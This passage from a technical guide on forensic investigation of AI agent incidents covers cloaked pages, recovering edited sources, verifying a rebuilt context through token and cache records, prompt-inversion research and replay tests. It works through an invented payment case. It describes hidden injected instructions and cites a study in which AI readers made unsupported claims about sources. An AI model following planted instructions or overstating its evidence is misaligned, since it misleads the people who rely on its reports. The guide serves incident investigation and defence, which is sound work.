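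| The difference follows the requested format | A text version served on request | Whether the text version was complete and accurate |
| The agent's name gets a refusal | A block on that name, or on visitors who can't prove it | Whether the real agent met the same block |
| Every fetch matches the snapshot | The agent's page is the one that people get now | Whether people got it during the run |
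| Every fetch agrees, but the snapshot differs | The page, or the site's treatment of the agent, has changed, or the site treats the testers differently | Whether people saw the snapshot's version during the run |

### Using the agent's own identity

An investigator can easily request a page under an agent's declared name, but a site may block that request even if it would serve the real agent. Chen and colleagues found 180 pages whose sites blocked a program calling itself Claude-User. Anthropic's real fetch tool, which uses the same name but sends requests from the company's published addresses, retrieved 77% of those pages. The tool itself declined to fetch another 14%, and the sites blocked only 2%. An investigator who tested only the copied name could wrongly conclude that the agent never got the page.

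A faithful test uses the same product, the same settings and the affected company's account. Investigators should turn off the tool's cache if they can, because it may return a stored copy, which wouldn't show how the site responds now.

Some agents also sign their requests. Cloudflare's *Web Bot Auth* describes how an operator signs each request with a private key and publishes the matching public key so that others can check the signature. Cloudflare's *Verified bots* lists this as one accepted proof of identity, alongside a published list of addresses with a stable name, and a lookup of the name registered for an address. Investigators can't produce the signature without the private key, so they need the operator's help.

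A signed request can be good evidence that the agent visited a page, but it can't authenticate the text that came back, because the signature covers only the request. Signing helps honest websites admit an agent, but a dishonest website could use the signature to recognize its target with near certainty.

A site may show the same signed service different pages depending on the customer. Cloudflare is experimenting with passing on information about the end user behind an agent, so that site owners can apply their rules to that person or company. A site could then treat the company in the payment case differently from investigators who use the same service through their own account.

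### Testing without alerting the site

A burst of visits under an agent's name will stand out in a small website's logs. Whoever is cloaking the page might then stop, delete the false version or start serving the investigators a harmless one. The Decoder reports that Cloudflare raised a similar concern when it introduced its decoys, warning that blocking malicious bots can tip off the people running them.

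Investigators should start by visiting the page once from an ordinary browser, on a network with no connection to the company, and once through the agent's own tool. They should save both responses before running the full series. It makes sense to do this before sending the letter that asks the supplier to preserve its records, because the letter also warns the supplier and the two visits take only a few minutes.

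Chen and colleagues did not log in, solve challenges meant to keep bots out, or bypass access controls. These limits are sensible for investigators too, because breaking them could cause legal trouble. Investigators should also avoid opening links that might confirm an order or a payment.

Pages can contain identifiers that reveal which visit produced a copy. Lane fetched one Time page four times and got a different ad identifier each time. An investigator who forwards such a copy to the website may reveal which visit was a test. But the identifier in the agent's own snapshot could be useful, because the advertising company may be able to look it up and confirm what it served.

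### The payment case

Investigators repeat the comparison for a week, under several identities and from three networks. Every fetch returns the old account number. This makes it less likely that the site is still cloaking, but doesn't rule out cloaking at 14:05. Whoever served the new number may have stopped once the money arrived, or may have shown it only to the company's network address. The results would also be the same if the page had changed for everyone and then changed back.

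The snapshot from call 12 can show whether the browser tool returned the new number during the run, which no later fetch can show. If the snapshot contains only the old number, the new one came from somewhere else, possibly a copying error in the summary.

But the snapshot can't show whether a person would have seen the new number at 14:05. Checking that requires a copy fetched by an ordinary browser at about the same time. Chen and colleagues recommend that AI search services also fetch pages as a browser, and flag text that appears only in the agent's copy. The harness of an accounts agent could make the same comparison for any page with bank details, fetching the second copy from a separate network, and hold the payment if the numbers differ. Some website owners may object to the extra visit. The check also wouldn't catch a false number that the page showed to everybody.

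## Recovering content that changed at its source after the run

When a page no longer contains what an agent apparently read, somebody may have edited it since the run. If the company kept no snapshot, investigators have to look for an older version elsewhere, such as with the page's owner, on the agent's machine or in a public archive. The same applies to documents, software packages and database rows.

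### How often pages change or disappear

Content drift is change over time in what a web address returns. The best-known figures on it are old. Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues (2016), in *Scholarly Context Adrift*, checked web references in scientific and medical articles published between 1997 and 2012 and found that about three in four led to content that had changed. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure and its diffusion* (2026) cites a 2017 study of references in doctoral theses, which found that 23% of links were dead and about 50% had drifted.

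Dead pages are easier to count than changed ones. Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* found that 25% of a sample of pages from 2013 to 2023 were no longer accessible by October 2023. The share was 38% for pages from 2013 and 8% for those from 2023. Pew counted a page as dead only if it returned a definite error, so a page whose text had been completely replaced still counted as live.

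In a newer measurement from October 2026, *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (Zhang, 2026) revisited web sources that AI systems had cited when answering experts' questions. Passages from those sources had been saved in 2023. Of 6,156 claim-source pairs, 11% pointed to dead pages, 36% failed in some other way, often because the site blocked the request, and 12% returned the success code, 200, without usable content. The remaining 40.5% had a usable page. Among those whose 2023 passage had supported the claim, 5.8% had a current page that no longer did.

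Zhang's rate is much lower than the 2016 rate mainly because Zhang counted only changes that removed support for a particular claim, while Jones and colleagues counted changes to a page's text. Zhang's measure is closer to what an investigator needs, but 5.8% is probably too low for pages involved in an incident, since their owners have a reason to edit them afterwards.

Unusable responses can also be mistaken for drift. If Zhang had treated every response with code 200 as the page, the apparent drift rate would have been 21.9%. Most of the extra cases were error pages, bot checks, or frames whose content had not loaded. One useful check is to request a made-up address on the same site and compare the two responses, because 13% of the sites that answered such a request returned code 200. Zhang also flagged text shorter than 930 characters and redirects to the homepage. Together, the three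 checks caught 86% of the unusable responses in a reviewed sample and wrongly flagged about 6% of the usable ones.

Even a real difference between a later download and what the agent received may have little to do with time. Ulloa, Mangold and colleagues (2024) recorded what the browsers of 412 German participants received on 34,108 visits to news articles, then downloaded the same addresses separately. According to a summary of *Beyond time delays*, about 34% of the content differed with almost no delay, and waiting 90 days added only 6.5 percentage points. Investigators who download a news article a month later and find different text should therefore consider whether their collection method caused the difference before assuming the article was edited.

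### Where older versions survive

| Source | What it dates | Who can alter it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki history | Each saved edit | Administrators, who can hide or delete versions | Templates and images as they stood at the time |
| Code repository | Each commit, and each upload in the host's records | Anyone with permission to rewrite the history | Files that nobody committed |
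| Shared document | Saved versions | The owner, by deleting the file | Small edits that the software merged |
| Website's publishing system | Each edit made through the system | Administrators, or an intruder with their access | Changes made directly to the site's files or database |
| Web server log | Each request | Administrators, the hosting company | The text that the server sent |
| Package registry | The release of each version | The registry; maintainers can usually only withdraw a version | Anything the package downloads during installation |
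| Database backup | The moment of the backup | Database administrators | Changes between backups |
| Cache on the agent's machine | The download | Anyone who uses the machine, including the agent | Pages that the software never cached or has since deleted |
| Web archive | Each capture | The archive, sometimes at the site owner's request | Everything between captures |

Wiki histories are usually complete, but wiki software often displays an old version of a page with today's templates and images. A warning that someone added to a template last week can therefore appear on a page from March, so investigators should also check the template's history.

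For a code repository, the host's record of when an upload arrived is better evidence than the commit dates, which can be false. If someone has since rewritten the history, the old files may survive in a colleague's copy of the repository or in the agent's own.

For a website, the publishing system's edit history and the server log work best together. The edit history shows which text was live at any given time, and the log shows when the agent visited and how much data it received. The amount of data can help identify the version, unless two versions have the same length, such as when they differ only in an account number. Many sites also use caches that deliver the old page for minutes or hours after an edit, so if the agent visited five minutes after an edit, investigators can't be sure which version it received.

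Package registries are among the better sources because the main ones for JavaScript and Python, npm and PyPI, don't let maintainers replace a published file under the same version number. Projects often have a lock file, which lists the exact version of each package and usually its hash, so investigators can download the package again and check that it matches. But registries remove malicious packages once someone reports them, and those are the ones an investigator is most likely to need. A copy may remain in the package cache on the agent's machine or with a security company.

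Backups can miss a short-lived change to a database. If someone alters a row in the morning and restores it in the afternoon, the backups from the nights before and after both contain the original value. Many databases keep a log of every change, which lets an administrator restore the data to a chosen minute on a separate machine. Companies often keep these logs for only a few days or weeks, so investigators should ask for them early. They also need the agent's original query and its access rights, because the restored database contains far more than the agent received.

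A company that keeps its documents in a store like ContextNest has less to reconstruct. ContextNest, designed by Sulpovar and colleagues, records which version of a document the agent read and lets the company rebuild the whole collection as it stood at an earlier checkpoint. But this works only for documents the agent read through the store.

A cache on the agent's machine may hold the page exactly as it arrived, with the server's date in the headers. Investigators should copy the cache before anyone runs the agent again, because revisiting the address can overwrite the saved page. An agent that runs in a temporary container normally loses its cache when the container closes. Browser history lasts longer but shows only addresses, titles and times. Ezell and colleagues note that public incident data leave out sensitive records such as an agent's browser history, so outsiders will usually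 have to request that history.

### Search results and feeds

Investigators usually can't recover search results or a personalized feed. The selection can depend on the account, the location, the state of the index and experiments the company was running at the time. The company may not have stored the list it returned. Repeating the search is a poor substitute. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) found that the sources cited by AI search services varied substantially between samples.

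The transcript may show which results the agent opened, but not the ones it didn't open. If the agent picked a fraudulent shop from a list of ten, investigators may never find out whether the genuine shop was on the list.

Individual posts from a feed may survive, but investigators have to be quick. Of nearly five million posts that Pew tracked on Twitter, now X, in spring 2023, 3% had disappeared within a day, 10% within a week and 15% within a month. About 6% of the posts disappeared and later came back, for example because a private account became public again, so a missing post is worth checking more than once.

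### What a web archive's copy can show

The largest public web archive is the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine. Each capture's address includes the date and time to the second in Coordinated Universal Time, so investigators have to convert it before comparing it with logs kept in local time. The archive's index also lists a hash for each capture, though a new advertisement alone can make two captures of the same page have different hashes.

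An archived page often combines parts captured at different times. The archive stores the text, images and scripts separately and puts them together when someone opens the page. If it has no copy of an image from the same moment as the text, it uses the one closest in time, which could be months older or newer. A price list stored as an image, for example, may not date from the same day as the text around it. The Wayback Machine can list the capture time of each part, and investigators should check the time for the part that matters to them.

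An archived page may also have a blank section if the archive didn't save the script that section depends on. If a saved script runs, it may load content from the live website and put today's text on an old page. Adding `id_` after the capture time in the address returns the stored file without the archive's own changes, so investigators can check whether the text was in that file.

Following links within the archive can also take an investigator to the wrong date. *Evaluating Sliding and Sticky Target Policies by Measuring Temporal Drift* (2013) explains that the Wayback Machine looks for the next page using the date of the current capture, not the date the user first requested. Someone who asks for March 12 might get a page from March 9, then click a link and land on February 20. Entering the original date again for each page keeps these date errors from accumulating.

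The archive's crawler may also have received a different version of the page than the agent did, or a bot check that the archive saved as if it were the page.

The lack of an archived capture is weak evidence that a page did not exist. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) estimates that a series of large crawls of German university websites between 2013 and 2021 captured, on average, 46% of the pages a crawler could have reached. Public search engines no longer help much in filling these gaps, since Google stopped offering its cached copies in 2024.

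### Publishers that restrict archive crawlers

Archives are also losing access to news sites and forums, whose owners fear that AI companies will collect their content from the archived copies. In August 2025, Reddit limited the Wayback Machine to archiving its homepage, according to SiliconANGLE's *Reddit says its blocking the Internet Archive to stop sneaky AI scrapers* (2025). The archive can no longer capture Reddit's posts, comments or profiles, which an agent may well read when looking for advice or product reviews.

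In late 2025, The New York Times imposed what the Wayback Machine's director called a "hard block" on the archive, according to The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine*. Engadget's *Publishers are blocking the Internet Archive* reports the newspaper's objection that the archive gives AI companies unauthorized access to its articles. The Financial Times restricts the archive selectively.

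The Next Web counts 241 news sites in nine countries that disallow at least one of the archive's four crawlers, though some may still admit the others. Many of these sites are local papers owned by USA Today Co. Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026) gives a later, higher count for the local press in the United States, and heise online's *Fighting AI training* notes that European media restrict the archive too.

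The Guardian lets the Internet Archive crawl its site but filters its articles out of the Wayback Machine's public interface, according to WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026). A copy may therefore exist that investigators can't open, but they can ask the archive or the newspaper for it.

Other publishers now exclude every bot they haven't approved. Deck (2026) reports in *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* that Dow Jones adopted this policy in May for its consumer news sites, including the Journal. About 2% of 1,000 leading English-language publishers have done the same. The Journal has approved more than 60 bots, including three from OpenAI, whose licensing deal covers the paper. Deck doesn't mention whether the Internet Archive's crawler is one of them. An agent could therefore be allowed to read an article that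 the archive isn't allowed to save.

### Archived pages in court

American courts have accepted archived pages, but they usually want a witness who can explain how the archive works. In *United States v. Gasperini* (2018), a federal appeals court upheld the use of Wayback Machine captures in a computer-intrusion trial. At the trial, an Internet Archive employee had described how the archive makes its copies and compared the exhibits with its records.

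Without such testimony, a court may reject a capture as evidence. In *Weinhoffer v. Davie Shoring* (2022), a dispute over an online auction, the trial court had taken the auction's terms from an archived page. Another federal appeals court ruled that a private archive is not clearly reliable enough for a judge to accept its contents as beyond dispute.

The Internet Archive supplies a standard affidavit for court use. In it, the archive confirms that a printout matches its records and warns that the capture date applies to the page's main file but not necessarily to its images. The affidavit can't prove that an agent received the same text, so investigators still have to connect the capture to the run.

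### Bounding an unknown version

If no source has the version from the time of the run, investigators can often narrow down what it contained:

1. Convert all times to one time zone, and use the time of the download if the agent's tool may have cached the page.
2. Find the last known copy before the run and the first one after it. Save the current page at once, because it may turn out to be the first later copy.
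3. Compare the disputed passage in the two copies.
4. Search the agent's messages and tool arguments for fragments of the page, such as quotations, numbers and links.
5. Rule out every version that doesn't fit the fragments.

Suppose a customer-service agent read a shop's refund policy on March 12. An archived copy from March 3 allows returns within 30 days, and one from March 20 allows 14. The version the agent read could match either copy or neither. If the agent sent a customer a whole sentence that appears only in the earlier copy, it probably read the earlier policy.

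The fragment has to be something the model could have got only from that page. The model could have learned a well-known shop's 30-day policy from its training data or another website, but it is unlikely to have learned a new discount code that way. Tool arguments are especially useful because the harness usually logs them exactly. For example, a request to open a link suggests that the link was on the page, although the model may have guessed the address.

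A fragment is evidence only for the passage it came from. The page may also have contained an instruction that the agent followed but never quoted, and that instruction may be missing from both the earlier and later copies.

If the two copies agree, the passage probably didn't change, especially if they are only hours apart, but somebody could have changed it and then changed it back. If they disagree and there are no fragments, investigators should list both versions as possible. Sometimes this uncertainty doesn't matter, for instance if both versions of the refund policy would have required the agent to reject the customer's claim.

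### The supplier's edit log

In the invented payment case, the supplier gives investigators the edit log from its publishing system. Someone changed the account number at 09:10 on the day of the run and changed it back at 17:40. The agent read the page at 14:05, when it showed the changed number to every visitor. Every later fetch returned the original number because the page had been changed back, so investigators no longer need cloaking to explain the difference.

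The conclusion doesn't depend on very accurate clocks. The visit came 4 hours and 55 minutes after the first edit and 3 hours and 35 minutes before the second. It still falls between the edits if the two companies' clocks differ by less than three and a half hours, for example because one log uses a different time zone. The agent could have received the old page only if a cache had kept it for nearly five hours.

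Other sources could easily have missed the change. Nightly backups would have held the old number both times. The change lasted eight and a half hours, so an archive that captured the page once a day at a random time would have had a 35% chance of recording it. With one capture a week, the chance would have been about 5%.

Investigators should compare the number entered at 09:10 with the one in the compaction summary and the account the agent paid. If all three match, the agent's own records support the log. The supplier could have altered the log, but it has little obvious reason to invent an entry showing that its website directed customers to the wrong account. The log may show which employee's login was used for the edits, but an intruder could have been using it.

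## Checking the rebuilt context against independent records

A rebuilt context is a hypothesis about what the model received. Investigators assemble it from transcripts, settings and compaction rules, and a single wrong rule can make it inaccurate. They should therefore test it against records they didn't use to build it, starting with the provider's token count for the call.

### Counting the tokens

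Before messages and tool definitions reach the model, software puts them into a template, which adds markers showing where each message begins and who wrote it. A tokenizer then splits the result into tokens. Investigators can usually download the template and tokenizer of an open-weight model, but for a closed model they need the provider's token-counting service.

Extra material, such as a tool definition, can take up more tokens than the messages. In Anthropic's *Token counting* examples, a four-word system prompt with the greeting "Hello, Claude" comes to 14 tokens, while a one-sentence question about the weather sent with one tool definition comes to 403.

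Investigators have to count tokens with the same model the agent used. Claude Fable 5.2 and several other recent Claude models produce roughly 30% more tokens from the same text than models before Opus 4.7. If investigators counted a 23,000-token context with an older model, they would get about 17,700, and the error would hide any smaller gap between the rebuilt context and the original.

Anthropic's token-counting service doesn't support most of the tools that run on Anthropic's servers and rejects requests that include them, but it does support context editing. If investigators send the full history with the original settings, the service returns the token counts before and after clearing, such as 70,000 and 25,000 in Anthropic's example. Investigators can use these counts to check their own list of which tool results the server cleared.

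### Adding up the usage record

The provider's usage record for the call gives the number to compare with, but providers treat cached tokens differently.

| Provider | Total input for one call |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | `input_tokens` + `cache_creation_input_tokens` + `cache_read_input_tokens` |
| OpenAI | `input_tokens`, which already includes cached tokens |
| Google Gemini | The input total, which already includes cached tokens |

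The Gemini row comes from *LLM Provider Usage Statistics*, a guide by Letta, which makes agent software. Mixing up the rules causes large errors. SyFI TraceLab, a University of Washington project that analyzes records of coding agents, found that about 96% of the agents' input tokens came from a cache. An investigator who read only Anthropic's `input_tokens` would therefore miss nearly all of a typical input. Adding cached tokens to OpenAI's total would count them twice.

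Even when added correctly, the sum can be too high if the call used tools on Anthropic's servers. Totals for a whole session are a poor substitute for the record of one call. For example, the `usage` field in Claude Code's results leaves out some of the work when a session uses subagents, and Anthropic recommends `modelUsage` for a complete total.

Small differences in token counts are normal. An earlier version of Anthropic's page on token counting describes its counts as estimates that may differ slightly from the actual input and may include tokens Anthropic adds. The page doesn't define "slightly", but investigators can measure the usual error on calls whose complete requests survive. If those counts are never off by more than 20 tokens, a gap of several hundred in the rebuilt context's count needs an explanation.

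### The missing 900 tokens

In the invented payment case, the rebuilt context for call 34 has 23,000 tokens. The usage record shows 21,000 tokens read from the cache, 2,000 written to it and 900 processed without it. That totals 23,900, so the rebuilt context is 900 tokens short.

Investigators first check the other calls and find the same gap of 900 on each, both before and after compaction. If the missing text had stayed in the history, the gap would have grown with each call. The constant gap suggests that the text is added for each call and then discarded.

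The cache figures suggest that it goes at the very end of the input. This harness marks the last stored message as the end of the section to cache, so the 900 uncached tokens must come after that message.

According to the company's firewall log, the request for call 34 was about 3.6 kB (roughly 900 tokens) larger than the rebuilt one. The missing text was therefore already in the request when it left the company's network, so the provider didn't add it.

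Finally, investigators run the same version of the harness against a server they control and capture what it sends. Each request ends with a 900-token reminder to keep the task list up to date. The harness never stores this reminder, and adding it to the rebuilt context makes the token count match. The reminder doesn't mention approvals, so the user's instruction to ask before paying is still absent from call 34.

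A matching token count can't show that the words are right, since "Ask before paying" and "Pay before asking" probably have the same number of tokens. Errors can also cancel out, for example if the rebuilt context lacks a 500-token instruction but includes a 500-token tool output that the harness had removed. Checking several calls makes this less likely, because the errors would have to cancel out in all of them.

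### Where the input first changed

Cache counters give some evidence about the words themselves, because a provider's cache covers only the unchanged beginning of a request. Anthropic notes that any change forces the model to reprocess everything after it.

In the payment case, the provider read 157,000 tokens from the cache on call 31 but only 14,000 on call 32. The standing instructions and tool definitions total 14,000 tokens, so they were unchanged, and the history after them was new. Compaction after call 31 should produce this pattern. On call 34, the provider read 21,000 tokens from the cache, which matches the length of call 33's entire stored input. If investigators had a complete log of call 33, they could be nearly certain of those first 21,000 tokens of call 34.

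A low count of cached tokens doesn't prove that the input changed. Caches expire, often while an agent waits for a person. TraceLab found that Claude's cache supplied 98% of input tokens on steps that followed a tool result but 83% on steps that a user started. A gateway can also interfere with caching. LiteLLM admitted in 2026 that it had failed to pass on some requests faithfully, including their caching instructions.

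Anthropic and OpenAI can both report the first difference between requests. Anthropic's *Cache diagnostics* describes an optional feature that reports whether the model, system prompt, tools or earlier messages changed. OpenAI's *Prompt cache diagnostics* lists similar reasons for a difference, including compaction. Both companies keep only hashes, token estimates and some settings, and only for a short time, so the harness has to request these comparisons during the run. Anthropic reports only the earliest difference, so a reordered tool list could hide an edit to earlier messages.

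Investigators may be able to read the changed text directly if the agent ran in the Visual Studio Code editor. Visual Studio Code's *Diagnose prompt caching with the Cache Explorer* describes a tool that shows consecutive requests side by side and marks where they differ. According to the documentation, the comparison doesn't prove how the provider processed a request.

### Hashes, byte counts and telltale phrases

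If the company stored a hash of the request body, investigators should first compare it with the hash of the rebuilt request body. A match confirms every character that the company sent. A mismatch is less informative because one extra space can cause it, but hashes of individual items can show which item is wrong.

Network logs are a rougher check. Encryption hides the words of a request but not its approximate size, so a firewall's byte count can reveal that the rebuilt context is missing a document. The count is too imprecise to reveal a missing sentence, especially if the harness compresses its requests or sends several over one connection. Byte counts are most useful alongside token counts. If the byte count matches the rebuilt request but the provider counted 900 more tokens than expected, the provider probably added the extra text.

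The model's output may also contain something that isn't in the rebuilt context. If a reply quotes a nine-digit reference number that appears in none of the recovered items, some text is almost certainly missing, since the model had about a one-in-a-billion chance of guessing the number. An ordinary phrase such as "as requested" doesn't show that text is missing, because the model could have written it anyway.

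### Testing whether the recorded output fits

When investigators have two possible versions of the context, they can ask which one makes the recorded output more likely. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Investigators give it one version of the context followed by the recorded output, and read off the probability of each token in that output. They then do the same with the other version and add up the differences:

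support for A over B = Σ [log P(token *i* | A, earlier output) − log P(token *i* | B, earlier output)]

A positive total favors version A. The check works well when the output depends on the disputed detail. For example, a model with a ten-digit account number in its context can copy it almost with certainty, while a model without it has about one chance in ten billion of guessing it. If the versions differ only in a greeting, the total will probably be close to zero.

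Identical runs of a model can produce different outputs, so running it again and looking for the same output is a simpler but less reliable check. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which one model gave 80 different outputs to the same input in 1,000 runs, even though it always chose the most likely token. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition slightly affects the result, and that order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that such differences rarely change an individual token, but once one token changes, the rest of the text can diverge. Scoring the recorded output avoids this divergence because the model always continues from the recorded text.

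Karvonen and colleagues developed a more sensitive score for checking whether a provider runs a model as advertised. The checker uses the same random seed as the provider, which fixes the random part of choosing each token. More than 98% of tokens then match. For the rest, the score measures how far the model was from choosing the recorded token. It detected a heavily compressed model almost perfectly from 300 output tokens. Without the seed, investigators can use ordinary probabilities, but they need about five to ten times as much output to detect some faults.

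Those tests varied the model's settings rather than its context, so the method may be less accurate at detecting a wrong prompt. An agent's harmful call may also be only a 50-token payment request, which leaves little text to analyze. Investigators can try the method today on an open-weight model, but for a closed model they would generally need the provider to run the test.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) tested its method on altered prompts. The method saves a fingerprint of the original run, made from the 128 largest values in the model's last layer. A checker later runs the model on the supposed context and compares fingerprints. The researchers added three hidden instructions, including a short one to always praise tacos. Each caused at least 67 mismatches among the 128 values, above the limit of 38, while honest runs on different hardware and software had at most 28.

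The fingerprints take up only 258 bytes per 32 output tokens. But the provider has to save them during the run, and Ong and colleagues acknowledge that small changes to a prompt are much harder to detect. A changed account number in a 23,900-token context could easily go undetected.

Investigators can compare results exactly if the provider removes the numerical variation. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a system that hashed the prompt, the model's raw scores for possible tokens, and the output. All hashes matched across 10,000 runs on two machines with the same type of chip, but the scores differed slightly on another type. Investigators could rerun a rebuilt context on such a system and check whether the result is identical. A matching output alone would be weaker evidence than matching scores, since many contexts could lead to the same short payment request.

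### Recovering a prompt from what the model produced

If part of the context is lost, investigators may hope to recover it from the model's output or internal state. In 2025, researchers claimed that language models are "invertible", meaning that the prompt can be recovered from the model's internal states. The claim doesn't apply to the text of a reply.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts almost never produce the same final internal state. For any two prompts, the distance between their final states is a smooth function of the model's weights. A function of this kind is either zero for all weights or zero only on a vanishingly small set of them. They found weights for which the states differ, which rules out the first possibility. They then showed that ordinary training from random initial weights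 has zero probability of producing weights in that small set.

The proof treats the numbers inside a model as exact, though real models round them. The researchers also compared about five billion pairs of prompts on real models and found no pair in which both prompts produced the same state.

Their method recovers the prompt one token at a time. It tries candidates for the next token, given those already recovered, until the model produces the recorded internal state at that position. It recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in an average of 28 seconds. But it needs the model's weights and the internal state at every position. The researchers left recovery from the final state alone to future work.

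*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) describes a related method that recovered 97.5% of ten-token prompts exactly on GPT-2. Mistakes can be detected because a wrong token leaves a much larger mismatch with the recorded state. The most accurate version took 27.5 seconds per token. At that speed, the 23,900 tokens of call 34 would take more than a week, even before allowing for a larger model and longer input. Investigators who already have a rebuilt context can instead run it through the model once and compare the resulting states with the recorded ones.

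*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how to extend the proof to the full list of next-token probabilities, with the same caveat about rounding. A reply contains much less information than that list. The model could answer "Done" to millions of different prompts, so no method can recover the prompt from that word alone.

Researchers have still recovered some short prompts from probabilities or text by training a second model to guess them:

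| Evidence | Access needed | Reported accuracy | Use in an investigation today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal states | The weights and the state at every position | 97.5–100% exact, mostly on GPT-2 prompts of 10–20 tokens | Only if someone saved the states, which is rare |
| Next-token probabilities | Thousands of probabilities for each output token, and a trained guessing model | 51% exact for Llama 2 Chat, 33% for Llama 3 Instruct | Possible leads on a short prompt that is still in use |
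| One text reply | The reply, and a guessing model trained on many other outputs | 65% exact for a very small model, 17% for Llama 2 7B | Leads only |

The figures for probabilities come from *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025). The paper's best result for Llama 2 Chat fell to 13% on conversational prompts unlike those used in training. Ordinary call logs don't contain the probabilities, so investigators would have to query the model again while the hidden prompt is still in use.

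The last row comes from *PTP* (Suhail, Naidu and colleagues, 2026), which trained a model to predict text backward, from the reply to the prompt. The test prompts were about 25–30 tokens long. The paper notes that several prompts can lead to similar replies, and its method can produce more than one candidate. Recovering longer system prompts takes more evidence. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) uses one reply to recover a user's prompt, but many replies from repeated queries to recover a system prompt.

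A recovered prompt can be convincing but wrong. In the Llama 2 7B test, 17% of the recovered prompts were exact, but the average similarity in meaning was 84%. A roughly correct prompt could still have "pay, then report" where the original had "ask before paying". Investigators shouldn't add recovered text to a rebuilt context unless another record confirms it.

### Choosing the checks

Investigators should start with stored hashes and token counts, which take little effort to check and need no access to the model's internals. Model-based checks are worth doing mainly when two versions of the context remain possible and the difference matters to the case.

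| Check | Error it catches | Error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Token count | Missing or extra text | Different text of the same length, errors that cancel out |
| Cache counters | A change near the beginning of the input | Later changes hidden behind the first one |
| Hash of the request | Any difference from what the company sent | Changes the provider made afterward |
| Network byte count | A large missing item that the company sent | Small changes, text the provider added |
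| Phrases in the output | Missing text that the model quoted | Missing text that it didn't quote |
| Likelihood of the output | A wrong detail that the output depended on | Text that hardly affected the output |
| Stored fingerprint of internal states | A different model or a substantially different prompt | Small changes in wording |
| Exact rerun without numerical variation | Any difference that changes the output | A difference that leaves the output the same |

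## Tracing an action to an item in the context

A rebuilt context that passes its checks shows what the model received on a call, but not which part of it led to the action. In the invented payment case, the agent may have paid because of the account number in the summary, the missing instruction or something else in the 23,900-token context. Investigators can make three claims about an item in the context, and each needs its own evidence.

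| Claim | Evidence it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The item was in the context | A logged request, or a rebuilt one that passes the checks | Whether the item had any effect |
| The action used a value found in the item | The same value in the item and the tool call, with no other likely source | Why the agent acted |
| The item caused the action | Runs of the same model with and without the item | Whether other items also contributed |

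An agent might copy an account number from a genuine invoice but make the payment because a planted email told it to, so the source of a value may not be the cause of the action. The absence of an item from the context can also cause an action, and in that case there is no value to match.

### Correct guesses about sources

In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that language models often claim more than the evidence supports when matching values to their sources. They used saved runs from AgentDojo Banking, a test environment with a simulated bank. Before each tool call, the agent had to explain its action and cite the inputs behind it by label, such as `in-3`. The researchers used a fixed rule to select 64 of 96 runs, each with a suitable value to trace, such as a recipient's account number.

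Two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then acted as investigators. For each case, they had to determine whether the value was in the user's request, which earlier tool outputs contained it, and which of those outputs the agent had cited. A script worked out the correct answers from the complete records.

The readers got packets of evidence, some of which included a table linking each label to a record. In one case, the agent read a bill, sent money to the account number on it and cited the label `in-3`. A reader without the table can correctly guess that `in-3` is the bill, but the justified answer is that the evidence is insufficient, because nothing in the packet confirms the guess.

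In 28 of the 64 cases, readers needed the table to identify the cited source:

| Reader and packet | Correctly declined to answer | Supported answer | Unsupported claim | Unsupported claims that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna, no table | 7 | 0 | 21 | 12 |
| Luna, with table | 0 | 21 | 5 | 0 |
| Sonnet, no table | 2 | 0 | 26 | 22 |
| Sonnet, with table | 0 | 24 | 4 | 0 |

Without the table, Sonnet still found every occurrence of the value in all 64 cases. It then made unsupported claims about the cited source in 26 of the 28 cases, and 22 of those claims were correct guesses.

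An ordinary accuracy score would mostly miss this problem. Across all 64 cases, the table raised the number of Sonnet's answers that matched the full record only from 46 to 49, but raised the number justified by the packet from 26 to 49. A second reader wouldn't reliably help either, because both readers made the same correct but unsupported claim in 11 cases. Replacing the labels with random strings reduced Luna's unsupported claims from 21 to 14 but made no difference to Sonnet's.

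Even with the table, each reader gave 12 to 16 unjustified answers out of 64, depending on the labels. A simple program that matched text and looked up labels made no mistakes on the same packets. Investigators should use such a program for these lookups and keep models for questions that need interpretation.

The study covers only 13 tasks at one simulated bank, and each reader answered only once per packet. Yun and colleagues removed the tables on purpose, so their results don't show how often real logs lack them. They also didn't test human investigators.

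A company should keep the table of labels for each run together with the user's original request, the tool calls and results in order, and the agent's explanation. An export that drops the table can turn a provable link into a guess. Reports should also distinguish between cases where the agent cited nothing, cases where the cited records don't contain the value, and cases where nobody can resolve the citation. They should name the version of the evidence behind each finding, because a table that turns up later can justify a claim that was previously only a guess.

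A resolved citation still shows only what the agent said it relied on. Finding the cause takes an experiment.

### Replaying the call

In a replay, investigators run the model again on the rebuilt context, with recorded tool outputs in place of live tools:

1. Load the complete input for the call, with the same model version, tool definitions and settings.
2. Disconnect the live tools, so that no payment goes out and no web page can change.
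3. Run the call many times and count how often the harmful action occurs.
4. Remove or restore one item, leave everything else alone, and run the call as many times again.
5. Compare the two rates.

Chen's test followed the same logic by restoring a rule that compaction had dropped. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) recommends holding fixed everything before the decision, because a rerun of the whole task may diverge for reasons unrelated to the change. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) applies the method to search agents by deleting one of ten retrieved documents and replaying from that step.

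Recorded outputs are enough only while the agent repeats its original actions. If it opens a page it didn't open in the original run, investigators have no recorded output to return. They can avoid this by stopping after the model's first response, but that response may contain neither a payment nor a question, so they should decide before starting how to count such responses.

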